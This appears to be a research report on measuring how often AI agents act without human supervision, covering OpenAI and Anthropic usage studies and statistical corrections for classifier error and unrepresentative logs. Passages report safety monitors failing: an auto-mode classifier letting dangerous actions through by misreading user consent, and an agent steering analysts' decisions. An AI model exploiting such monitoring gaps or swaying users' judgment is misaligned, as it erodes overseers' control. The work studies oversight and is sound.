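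OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) measures how much work people delegate by having a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual users who made at least one request worth more than an hour of work rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. The share who made one worth more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. These estimates come from 0.1% of individual users, all of whom had let OpenAI train on their data, and OpenAI advises treating them as directional.

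The percentages are shares of users, not requests, so they may greatly overstate how common long tasks are. If 1,000 people each made 100 requests in a month, and 256 of those people each made one eight-hour request, that would be 25.6% of users but only 0.26% of requests. The estimates also describe human working time, which is a poor guide to how long the agent ran or whether anyone was watching.

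Codex users can run several agents at once. In the week before June 11, 2026, about two thirds of individual and organisational users never ran more than one at a time. Among OpenAI's workers, that share was only 10.7%, and 28.6% ran at least five at once at some point.

The running times put some limit on live monitoring. OpenAI workers at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent turns on an average day. Someone who watched one agent at a time for 12 hours would see at most 17% of that work, though they might still approve important actions or review the results before release. The median worker's agents ran for only 2.5 hours.

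According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has an approval policy that determines when it must ask the user, for example before using the network. Data on how often people choose a permissive policy would be direct evidence about supervision. The Codex study describes intensive use by output, task length, reuse of stored instructions, running time and the number of simultaneous agents, none of which records the approval policy.

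Studying one product also misses many agent actions in other products and includes turns that involve none. In the week before June 11, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool. ChatGPT has far more users, so it could account for more tool-using turns than Codex.

*Research acceleration* (2026), a later OpenAI release, covers the company's researchers, who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy systems. This means people supervise the overall direction of the work, but it doesn't establish how many individual actions anyone reviews.

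### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or Claude. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

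Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The number was about eight when users kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude did most of the planning. Novices' prompts typically led to five actions and experts' to 12. About 2% of the sessions studied, or roughly 8,000, averaged over 100 actions per prompt.

These figures show how much people delegate, but not whether anyone reviews the actions that follow. Suppose a user asks for a new version of a website and Claude chooses the command that releases it. In the study, that execution decision would count as Claude's whether the user approved the command or was asleep when it ran.

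An agent may also strongly influence the decisions that users make themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Because the assignment was random, the agent's ability to recognise the better option can't explain the agreement.

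The study of 400,000 sessions did not measure stakes directly, but its results suggest that they may be rising. Operating software, which includes deploying it and running live systems, grew from 14% to 21% of sessions, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The estimated market value of the average task rose by 27%, but market value is a poor guide to possible harm, since a high-value task such as writing an expensive report may be harmless.

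The most important omission is non-interactive use, in which a script starts the agent and often nobody is there to answer a question. Anthropic left out these sessions, which it says are a substantial share of activity, along with use through third-party code editors and software development kits. The February study's Claude Code figures also cover only interactive sessions, and OpenAI excludes non-interactive turns from its running times. For example, if a quarter of all sessions were non-interactive and none of those had human approval, a 25% auto-approve rate among the rest would mean that 44% of all sessions ran without approval.

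### Different meanings of autonomy

Other usage reports contain figures on how much people delegate to AI, which don't show how closely they supervise the work. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decides for itself. Claude Code averages 0.37 points more than Anthropic's chat and Cowork products, and about two thirds of the gap arises because people delegate more when doing the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Someone may still read the post carefully before publishing it.

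In a September 2025 report, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses of its API followed "automation" patterns, in which the customer hands over a task instead of working through it with the model. This is compatible with the February study's finding that 73% of calls had human involvement, because a person can hand over a task and still approve the result. The two figures also cover different periods and count different things.

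*The Shift to Agentic AI* reports that Yang and colleagues (2025) found people using the browser agent from Perplexity, an AI search and agent company, for a broad range of tasks, including shopping, travel and career matters. In 2026, Yang and colleagues compared matched tasks on Perplexity's Search product and its more autonomous Computer product, and found that Computer did substantially more of the work for users and shortened completion times. The studies show agents moving beyond software into tasks where an error could cost a user money, but who checked a purchase can't be determined from the range of tasks or the time saved.

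Data from services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to models from many companies, could make estimates less dependent on a single provider's customers. But when a person approves an agent's action, they usually do so in the customer's software, where a routing service can't see the approval any better than the model's provider can.

The studies with the most relevant measures differ in these ways:

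| Study | Population seen | Unit | Period | Measure of supervision | Measure of stakes | Main exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026, API | Customers of Anthropic's public API | Tool call | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Apparent human involvement; safeguards | Irreversibility; risk score | Reviews in customers' own systems |
| Anthropic, February 2026, Claude Code | Interactive users | Session or turn | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Full auto-approve; interruptions | None for individual actions | Non-interactive use |
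| Anthropic, June 2026 | About 235,000 interactive Claude Code users | Session | October 2025 to April 2026 | None; share of decisions made by the user | None; estimated task value | Non-interactive use, third-party editors and development kits |
| *The Shift to Agentic AI* | Individual and organisational Codex users; OpenAI workers | Mostly users | Mainly November 2025 to June 2026 | None; running time and simultaneous agents | None; estimated task length | Non-interactive turns, in running times |
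| Anthropic, August 2026, usage figures | Claude Code users | Prompt, user or session | Around June 2026 | Approval rate; bypassed prompts; standing rules | None | Non-interactive sessions, in the bypass figure |
| Anthropic, August 2026, graded sessions | Accounts that opted in to data use | Flagged session | May to June 2026 | Manual approval or auto mode; how explicitly the user asked | Severity of harm | Sessions that safety systems did not flag |

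## Correcting for errors by the classifier that labels the logs

Most of the percentages in these studies depend on how a model labeled the logs, and privacy limits kept Anthropic from inspecting most of the data by hand. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged.

False alarms distort prevalence estimates most for rare categories, because non-cases far outnumber cases. Suppose 500 of 100,000 tool calls are unsupervised high-stakes actions, a true prevalence of 0.5%, and the classifier has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

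| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Non-cases | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| All calls | 1,395 | 98,605 | 100,000 |

The classifier labels 98.9% of all calls correctly, but it flags about 1.4% of calls, nearly three times the true share, and 71% of its flags are false. A classifier that never flagged anything would label 99.5% of calls correctly, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether the count is right.

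The image-sharing company Pinterest has this problem when it estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1% of views are violations, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of the other views will produce about as many false flags as true ones.

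### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists correct for such errors with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let t be the true prevalence, p the flagged share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flags consist of the cases that the classifier catches and the non-cases that it flags by mistake:

p = Se × t + (1 − Sp) × (1 − t)

Collecting the terms in t gives p = (Se + Sp − 1) × t + (1 − Sp), and solving for t gives the correction:

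t = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, t = (0.01395 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00395 / 0.79 = 0.005, which is the true rate of 0.5%.

The corrected estimate depends heavily on the assumed specificity. Assuming 99.5% instead of 99% would give a prevalence of 1.1%, more than double the true value, and assuming 98.5% would give a negative prevalence. Sensitivity matters much less here. Assuming 90% instead of 80% gives 0.44%.

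A correction can depend on very little data, as a medical example shows. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. That gives a specificity of 97% and a corrected prevalence of 2.4%. If that person had tested negative, the corrected prevalence would have been nearly 6%.

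The formula fails when a classifier flags cases and non-cases equally often, because the denominator is zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found a similar failure in the automated checks on an agent that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the checks flagged none of the conversations, so no correction can recover the prevalence of defects from the checks' results.

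The model that scored the conversations often detected the defects, writing 114 notes across 220 conversations about faults in the cart or the order confirmation step. It filed 113 of these notes under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no category for such faults, and the final check did not use its scores anyway. An analyst should therefore check that the classifier has a label for what it is supposed to find before trusting a low count.

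### What these errors do to Anthropic's figures

In the known cases where Claude mislabelled Anthropic's tool calls, it reported that a human was involved when none was. One cause is that a transcript can contain a person's words even when nobody is steering the agent, for example when the agent is moderating a user's message.

If we are counting "no human involved" cases, such errors are misses rather than false alarms. Correcting for them therefore raises the published 27%, roughly by dividing it by the classifier's sensitivity. The true share would be about 30% if the sensitivity were 90%, 34% if it were 80%, and 45% if it were 60%.

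The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode tends to err in the same direction. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through. In most of them, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted something in the session as the user's consent, such as a vague request to clean up a proposed code change.

The label for irreversible actions is more vulnerable to false alarms because these actions are rare. A classifier with a specificity of 99.2% would flag 0.8% of calls as irreversible, which is the published figure, even if none were. At a specificity of 99.6%, about half of the flags would be false.

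A single misreading can make both labels wrong, so correcting each label separately does not give the share of calls that are both unsupervised and irreversible. For example, a classifier that mistakes an automated test for real use may wrongly label a call as both. Auditors should therefore check the combination as its own category.

### Test traffic and reviews outside the log

Even a classifier that reads every transcript perfectly will make mistakes when a transcript lacks a crucial fact. Anthropic's labels do not separate real use from evaluations or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

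Tests are likely to inflate the estimate, because testers choose dangerous tasks on purpose. The analyst therefore has to remove tests from both the apparent cases and the total calls. If 5,000 of the 100,000 calls in the earlier example were tests, including 300 of the 500 apparent cases, the prevalence in real use would be 200 in 95,000, or 0.21%.

The estimate will also be too high if people review agents' work outside the log. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and they return finished code changes for people to review by morning. The log shows hours of work with no human, yet a person sees the code before anyone adopts it. But the review would come too late for actions that took effect overnight, such as deleting shared data.

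These reviews mean that 27% is a lower bound only on the share of calls with no human in the transcript. Suppose the classifier's sensitivity is 80%, which makes the corrected share 34%, and people review a quarter of those calls in another system before they take effect. Then about 25% of calls have no human review, slightly less than the published 27%. The two errors partly cancel in this example, but with other numbers either error could be much larger than the other.

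Linking records from different systems can reveal some of the missing reviews. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code telemetry with data from GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. The study uses the combined data to examine productivity, but similar data could show whether a person approved a change before its release.

### How large an audit has to be

To measure a classifier's errors, people can establish the truth for a random sample of calls. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling: the machine labels every call, and people then check some of them. If the analyst uses the audit only to estimate specificity for the Rogan-Gladen formula, it has to be very large. In the example with a true prevalence of 0.5%, the results would typically fall in these ranges, even if the analyst knew the sensitivity and flagged share exactly:

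| Non-cases audited | Measured specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.4% to 99.6% | Below 0% to 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 98.8% to 99.2% | 0.25% to 0.75% |
| 60,000 | 98.9% to 99.1% | 0.4% to 0.6% |

Published audits are often far smaller. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had three audited negatives, and three of its four corrected estimates fell below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 audited items for each of two systems. After correction, the difference between the systems could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points.

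*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced an alternative method of the same name. The analyst takes the share of all calls that the classifier flags and subtracts the classifier's overcount in the audit. If the classifier flags 140 of 10,000 audited calls and people find 50 true cases among them, it overcounted by 0.9 percentage points, so a flagged share of 1.4% across all calls becomes an estimate of 0.5%. The method makes no assumptions about how the classifier works, but the audit has to be a random sample of the population being studied.

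Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples. They also examine a tuned version of prediction-powered inference that gives machine labels less weight when they are less informative.

But for a rare category, either method can give a worse estimate than ignoring the classifier and counting the cases in the audit. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that machine labels with a Rogan-Gladen correction have the greatest advantage over human labels alone when prevalence is near 50%. At 0.5%, false alarms add more noise than the extra data remove.

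For rare categories, it is better to sample the flagged and unflagged calls separately. The analyst multiplies the share of true cases in each group by that group's share of all calls, and adds the results. In the example, 28.7% of flagged calls and 0.10% of unflagged calls are cases, so the estimate is 1.4% × 28.7% + 98.6% × 0.10% = 0.5%. The classifier only has to divide the calls into useful groups, because the estimate is valid as a result of the random sampling within each group and the weighting, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains for a similar design.

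The standard variance formulas give these approximate audit sizes for an estimate within 0.1 percentage points of the true 0.5%, assuming unlimited machine-labelled calls and no mistakes by the auditors:

| Method | Calls to audit |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with both error rates from a random audit | 66,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | 42,000 |
| Counting cases in a random audit, without the classifier | 19,000 |
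| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 15,000 |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged calls | 5,500 |

The last design works best with about 900 flagged and 4,600 unflagged calls. Auditors would expect to find only about five cases among the unflagged calls, so the margin of 0.1 points is rough. Reading only the flagged calls would still be a mistake, because it would give an estimate of 0.4% and miss a fifth of the cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends sampling both groups within every subgroup of interest and concentrating on the unflagged items most likely to be misses.

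Pinterest uses a risk score to choose which content to label, then weights each item to correct for the uneven sampling. Dobi and colleagues report that the resulting sample contains 6 to 11 times as many violations as one chosen by views alone. A provider could sample tool calls that can move money or delete data in the same way.

### Who should do the auditing

People also miss rare cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes an experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled items were positive. Labellers missed fewer positives when 50% of the practice items with known answers were positive, rather than 20%, and when they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Fatigue may also make them miss more. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session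 but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auditors of agent logs should therefore work in short sessions with some known cases mixed in. They also shouldn't see the classifier's label, because it may sway them.

Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as ground truth. In its study of 400,000 sessions, it instead compared some of the classifier's labels with automatic records. The records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code. This suggests that few of those labels were false, but the comparison doesn't measure how many code-changing sessions the classifier put in other categories.

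Customers are best placed to check facts that the transcript doesn't show. A provider could send customers a random sample of their own calls and ask whether each one was a test, whether it took effect, and whether a person had reviewed it first. Customers may want to appear careful, so the provider should ask for the approval record where one exists.

Some customers won't answer. If a provider asks about 1,000 calls, gets answers for 600 and learns that 120 of those were unsupervised, the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 12% to 52%. To report 20%, the share among the 600, the provider would have to assume that the customers who didn't reply supervise their agents about as much as those who did.

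### Why error rates have to be measured again

A classifier can be accurate in one setting and poor in another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two AI models mark other models' answers to exam questions. The judges' sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, ranged from 0.67 for one model's mathematics answers to 0.09 for another's biology answers. In one subject, correcting two answering models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

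The same mistake could make one sector look much riskier than another. Suppose 0.5% of calls in both software and healthcare are cases, and the classifier's sensitivity is 80% in both, but its specificity is 99.5% in software and 98% in healthcare. An analyst who applied the software error rates to healthcare would estimate that 2.4% of healthcare calls are cases, nearly five times the true rate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* points out that a larger audit does not solve this kind of problem, because it only measures the wrong population's error rates more precisely.

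Lee and colleagues show, however, that Rogan-Gladen stays accurate when prevalence changes but the classifier's error rates don't, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the audit comes from a population with a different prevalence. So an old audit could still be useful after customers switch off more approval prompts, if the classifier has the same error rates on the new mix of calls.

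Changing the classifier can also create a false trend. In Anthropic's test of auto mode's classifier, the fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full two-stage system wrongly blocked 0.4%. If 0.5% of actions were dangerous, the first stage alone would flag about 8.9% of all actions, and the full system about 0.8%. An analyst who switched from the first stage to the full system without a new audit would report a steep fall in dangerous actions even though their true rate had not changed.

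Auditing ten sectors separately, with 5,500 calls checked in each, would take 55,000 checks for every new version of the classifier, or about 4,600 hours at five minutes per check. A provider could reduce this work by pooling sectors that prove to have similar error rates. It could also keep the same classifier for as long as possible and, when the classifier has to change, run the old and new versions on the same months of calls.

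## Correcting for who ends up in the data

Auditing the labels corrects mistakes about the actions in a log, but it reveals nothing about actions that never reached one. Three quantities determine how far those missing actions distort an estimate, and Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, connects them in one formula:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the share of cases in the log minus t, the true share in the population, and f is the coverage. ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the log and being a case. σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which equals √(t × (1 − t)). The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the records got into the log, provided the labels are correct.

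Take a population of one million deployments, 5% of which are cases, and a log that covers 100,000 of them. If ρ is 0.02, then:

error = 0.02 × √(0.9 / 0.1) × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.02 × 3 × 0.218 = 0.013

The log therefore shows 6.3% instead of 5%. A correlation of only 0.02 is enough to cause this error, and it reflects a small difference in what gets logged: 12.6% of the cases are in the log, compared with 9.9% of the other deployments. The usual margin of error for 100,000 records is only about 0.15 percentage points, so an analyst who trusted it would report a range of 6.2% to 6.5%, well above the true rate.

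Meng also works out how large a random sample would have the same typical error. This is the effective sample size:

effective size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ² = (0.1 / 0.9) × (1 / 0.0004) ≈ 278

The 100,000 logged deployments are thus no more informative about prevalence than about 280 drawn at random. The formula uses coverage rather than the number of records, so with ten million records from a population of 100 million, the effective size would still be 278. Meng estimates that ρ was about −0.005 for people's willingness to report that they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. Even a correlation that small made 2.3 million responses only as informative as about 400 random ones.

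For rare behaviour, ordinary ideas of a "small" correlation are misleading. If the log in the example missed every one of the 50,000 cases, ρ would be only −0.08. An analyst can't calculate ρ from the log alone, because everything in the log has the same value for "being in the log". The calculation also requires information about the rest of the population.

### What happened to the large vaccine surveys

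The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) provided outside information of this kind for COVID-19 vaccination in the United States by compiling counts of first doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with those counts.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
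|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points too high |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points too high |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's effective sample size for this question was below 10. The CDC figure fell within the smallest survey's stated margin of error in 10 of 11 waves.

Careful recruitment did more than weighting to make the surveys accurate. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. Facebook invited its own active users, and about 1% of them took part. Facebook's survey also wasn't weighted for education or race, but that explains only some of its error, since the Census Bureau's survey was weighted for both and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues then reweighted one Axios-Ipsos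 wave using only age and gender, to roughly imitate Facebook's method. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, when Facebook's was 11 points too high.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked, two also missed the CDC figure. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37 points in the Facebook survey and 14 points, still a large error, in a designed survey about a tenth as large.

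In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the US Facebook survey, object to this use of Meng's formula. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they designed it to detect changes and compare places. They calculate that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people, not 10, to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did on March 27, 2021. A log of agent activity could likewise be poor for estimating prevalence but still useful for comparing sectors, if its bias is similar in each.

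Their other objection matters for anyone who hopes to measure ρ once and reuse it. Suppose that half the population is twice as likely to be vaccinated as the other half, and four times as likely to answer the survey. The survey then shows 18% vaccinated when the true rate is 15%, and 72% when it is 60%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, and ρ nearly triples, although nobody's chance of answering has changed. So an analyst who measured ρ for agents this year couldn't simply reuse it next year if unsupervised use had spread.

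Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that people may misreport their vaccination status, in which case the calculated ρ reflects both wrong answers and unrepresentative respondents. The classifier's mistakes would have the same effect in agent logs, so analysts should correct the labels before measuring selection.

### Post-stratification and raking

The simplest correction is to divide the population into groups, or cells, and give each cell its proper weight. Suppose a log contains too many deployments from large organisations:

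| Organisation | Share of log | Share of population | Cases among logged deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Small | 20% | 60% | 30% |

The raw log shows 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. Post-stratification replaces the log's proportions with the population's, which gives 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%. In general, if cell j contains N_j of the N units in the population and ȳ_j is the share of cases among its logged units, then:

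estimate = Σ (N_j / N) × ȳ_j

The analyst needs to know which cell each logged deployment belongs to and how large each cell is in the population. The estimate is right if, within each cell, logged and unlogged deployments have the same share of cases on average.

When only separate totals are available, such as the number of deployments by size and the number by sector, analysts can use raking. They first scale the weights so that the weighted counts by size match the known totals, then scale them again to match the totals by sector. The second step usually upsets the match on size, so they repeat both steps until the weights stop changing. Raking doesn't require a count of small hospitals, but it does rely on the log for the relationship between size and sector. If small hospitals are much scarcer in the log than you would expect from the shortage of small organisations and the shortage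 of hospitals, raking will leave them underrepresented.

The population totals needed to correct a sample of agents are missing. Business registers can supply the number of hospitals but not the number of agents that hospitals run, and a provider can count only its own customers' deployments. Pollsters can occasionally weight to an official count of the thing they are measuring, but nobody publishes such a count for unsupervised agents. According to Bradley and colleagues, the AP-NORC panel began in June 2021 to weight its COVID surveys to the CDC's vaccination count, which forces the error in its vaccination estimate to zero.

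Weighting can also make an estimate worse. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Si, 2020) splits the error of the raw average into two parts. The first arises because cells with different shares of cases also have different coverage, and the second because logged and unlogged units differ within cells. Post-stratification removes only the first. If the two parts have opposite signs, they offset each other in the raw average, so removing the first can leave a larger error.

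Weighting a log of agent activity by sector could easily make the estimate worse if it removes only one of two biases that offset each other. For example, software companies might be overrepresented in the log and run more unsupervised agents than other companies, which would raise the estimate by 3 points. Within every sector, engineers who remove approval prompts might also tend to turn off telemetry, which would lower it by 4 points. The estimate from the raw log would then be 1 point too low. Weighting by sector would correct only the first bias, leaving the estimate 4 points too low.

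### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Finer cells make it easier to believe that the logged and unlogged units in each cell are alike, but many of those cells will contain only a few records. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, copes with thin cells by using a statistical model to predict each cell's share of cases from characteristics such as sector and size. The analyst blends this prediction with the cell's own records, then weights the results by population as before. In Si's version, the blended figure for cell j is approximately:

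(ȳ_j + δ_j × prediction) / (1 + δ_j), where δ_j = σ_j² / (n_j × σ_θ²)

Here n_j is the number of records in the cell, σ_j² is the variance among units within the cell, and σ_θ² is the variance of the cells around the model's predictions. When n_j is small, δ_j is large and the estimate depends mostly on the model's prediction.

Suppose the log has records of four agents in small hospitals, two of the agents are cases, and the model predicts a 20% share of cases. With a within-cell variance of 0.16 and a between-cell variance of 0.01, δ_j is 4 and the blended figure is 26%. With 400 records and the same 50% share of cases, δ_j is 0.04 and the blended figure is 49%.

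Even a very large poll can be wrong if its respondents are unrepresentative. *Forecasting with nonrepresentative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2013) recalls that the magazine Literary Digest received more than two million replies to its poll on the 1936 US presidential election and predicted a landslide for the losing candidate. But MRP has worked on some very unrepresentative data. In 2012, the same researchers ran a daily poll on the Xbox gaming platform, which collected over 750,000 responses, only 7% of them from women (*Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data*, written by one of the team for Messy Matters). After they adjusted the responses with MRP, their estimates were in line with those of leading poll analysts.

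Si stresses that MRP depends on background information strongly related to the outcome. Election researchers know a lot about the make-up of the electorate and which characteristics predict a vote, but researchers know much less about what predicts whether someone supervises an agent. Company size and sector may be weak predictors compared with, say, a manager's attitude to risk, which logs don't record.

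MRP also needs some records from every part of the population. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) lists this among the assumptions of classical MRP. If every bank that lets agents move money has zero data retention, the log has no content from that cell. The calculation will still produce a figure for that cell, but it will be extrapolated entirely from the model, and nothing in the result will show this.

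### Inverse-probability weighting with a reference sample

An analyst without population totals can instead use a reference sample, which is a random sample of the target population. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) shows how to do this when the reference sample records the same background characteristics as the log but not the outcome. For agents, a random survey of organisations could serve as the reference sample, even if it included no questions about supervision.

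The analyst first estimates each logged unit's propensity, its chance of entering the log given its characteristics. Each unit in the reference sample has a survey weight d, the number of units in the population that it represents. Chen and colleagues choose the coefficients of a logistic model for the propensity π(x) so that two totals agree:

Σ x over the log = Σ d × π(x) × x over the reference sample

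In other words, if the chances are right, applying them to the population that the reference sample represents should reproduce the composition of the log. Each logged unit then gets a weight of one divided by its propensity:

estimate = Σ (y / π) / Σ (1 / π), with both sums over the log

The earlier log with too many large organisations might hold 1,000 deployments, 800 from large organisations and 200 from small ones. If the reference sample indicates that the population has 4,000 deployments from large organisations and 6,000 from small ones, the propensities are 20% and 3.3%, and the weights are 5 and 30. The log contains 80 cases from large organisations and 60 from small ones. Weighted, these represent 400 + 1,800 = 2,200 cases among 10,000 deployments, or 22% again.

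With just two cells, this method is equivalent to post-stratification, but the model can also handle many characteristics at once, including continuous ones such as the number of employees. The unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The 1,000 records provide about as much information as 500 equally weighted ones, and mislabelling one record from a small organisation shifts the estimate six times as much as mislabelling one from a large organisation.

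Chen and colleagues show that pooling the log and the reference sample, then predicting which of the two each record came from, estimates the wrong probability. In their simulations, the raw average was about 28% too high. The better of two versions of this shortcut reduced the error to between 14% and 17%, and the correct weights reduced it to below 1%.

The method requires that, among units with the same recorded characteristics, entering the log is unrelated to the outcome. It also requires that every unit have some chance of entering the log. Agents on privately run models violate this second condition because they are never logged, and no weighting of the logged agents can represent them. Chen and colleagues do not correct for this problem, noting that doing so requires more information about the missing units.

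The data for the other units are also lacking. A reference sample of agent deployments would need to be drawn from a list of all deployments, which nobody has. A sample of organisations is feasible, but an organisation may not know how many agents its staff have set up. The survey and the log would also have to define "deployment", "sector" and "agent" the same way.

### Doubly robust estimation

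Doubly robust estimation combines the propensity model with a model that predicts the outcome. The analyst fits the outcome model to the log, applies it to the reference sample, and then corrects the result by the model's average error in the weighted log. With m(x) as the predicted chance that a unit with characteristics x is a case, the estimate is:

estimate = [Σ d × m(x) / Σ d] + [Σ (y − m(x)) / π ÷ Σ 1 / π]

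The first bracket uses the reference sample and the second uses the log. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) restates that in large samples, the estimate approaches the truth if either model is correct, which is the property that gives the method its name.

The log with too many large organisations shows why. Suppose the outcome model ignores size and predicts 14% for everyone, so the first bracket is 14%. The model's average error, actual minus predicted, is −4 points for large organisations and +16 for small ones. With correct weights, the mean error is 0.4 × (−4) + 0.6 × 16 = 8 points, which brings the estimate to 22%. Suppose instead that the outcome model correctly predicts 10% and 30%, but the propensity model ignores size. The first bracket is already 22%, and the errors in the log average zero, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate.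 If both models ignore size, the estimate is 14%, the same as the raw rate in the log.

In simulations, Chen and colleagues left an important characteristic out of one model at a time. The method that relied only on that model was then off by about 24%, while the doubly robust estimate was off by 0.2% or less. They didn't report a simulation in which both models were wrong, though that seems the most likely situation with agents. Si cites a 2007 comparison by Kang and Schafer in which many doubly robust methods beat simple inverse-probability weighting, but none did better than simply predicting the missing outcomes with a regression.

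Using two models also doesn't protect against bias from a characteristic that nobody recorded. Chen and colleagues analysed 9,301 people from nine online opt-in samples. Adjusting for ordinary characteristics such as age, race and education gave similar results with two different reference surveys. But when they also adjusted for whether people did volunteer work, which only one of the reference surveys recorded, the estimated shares taking part in school groups and service organisations fell substantially. This may well be because people who volunteer for surveys are more likely to volunteer for other things.

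The equivalent for agents would be a question closely related to supervision, such as whether an organisation has a written rule about when agents may act alone. A provider could ask its customers this question, and a reference survey could ask it of a random sample. This would probably help more than another ten questions about size and sector.

### Which population to weight to

All these methods need a clearly defined target population, and the obvious choice can be wrong. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works for the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 US adults who used AI assistants. Researchers normally weight surveys of adults to match census figures, but Zou weighted the sample to match the population of AI users, because everyone in it used AI and users differ from other adults. For example, in a survey described by Parikh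 and colleagues, 41% of adults with a bachelor's degree rarely or never used AI, compared with 73% of those without a high school diploma.

No census of AI users exists, so Zou estimated how many adults in each combination of age and education use AI. She multiplied the number of adults in each group by a usage rate estimated from published adoption surveys, then raked her sample to match the results.

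The usual approach of weighting to the adult population can distort an accurate estimate for AI users. Suppose that half of all adults are under 45, and that 80% of these younger adults use AI, compared with 40% of older adults. Two thirds of AI users are then under 45. If 30% of the younger users and 15% of the older ones run an unsupervised agent, the share among all users is 25%, which a perfectly representative sample of users would show. Weighting that sample to the adult population would give the two age groups equal weight and lower the estimate to 22.5%.

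Weighting by age and education reduced the precision of Zou's estimates only slightly. Her 1,999 weighted responses gave about as much precision as 1,800 unweighted ones, though adding industry to the weights reduced this to about 1,300. She recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They may be more experienced with AI than other users of the same age and education, which the weights can't correct for.

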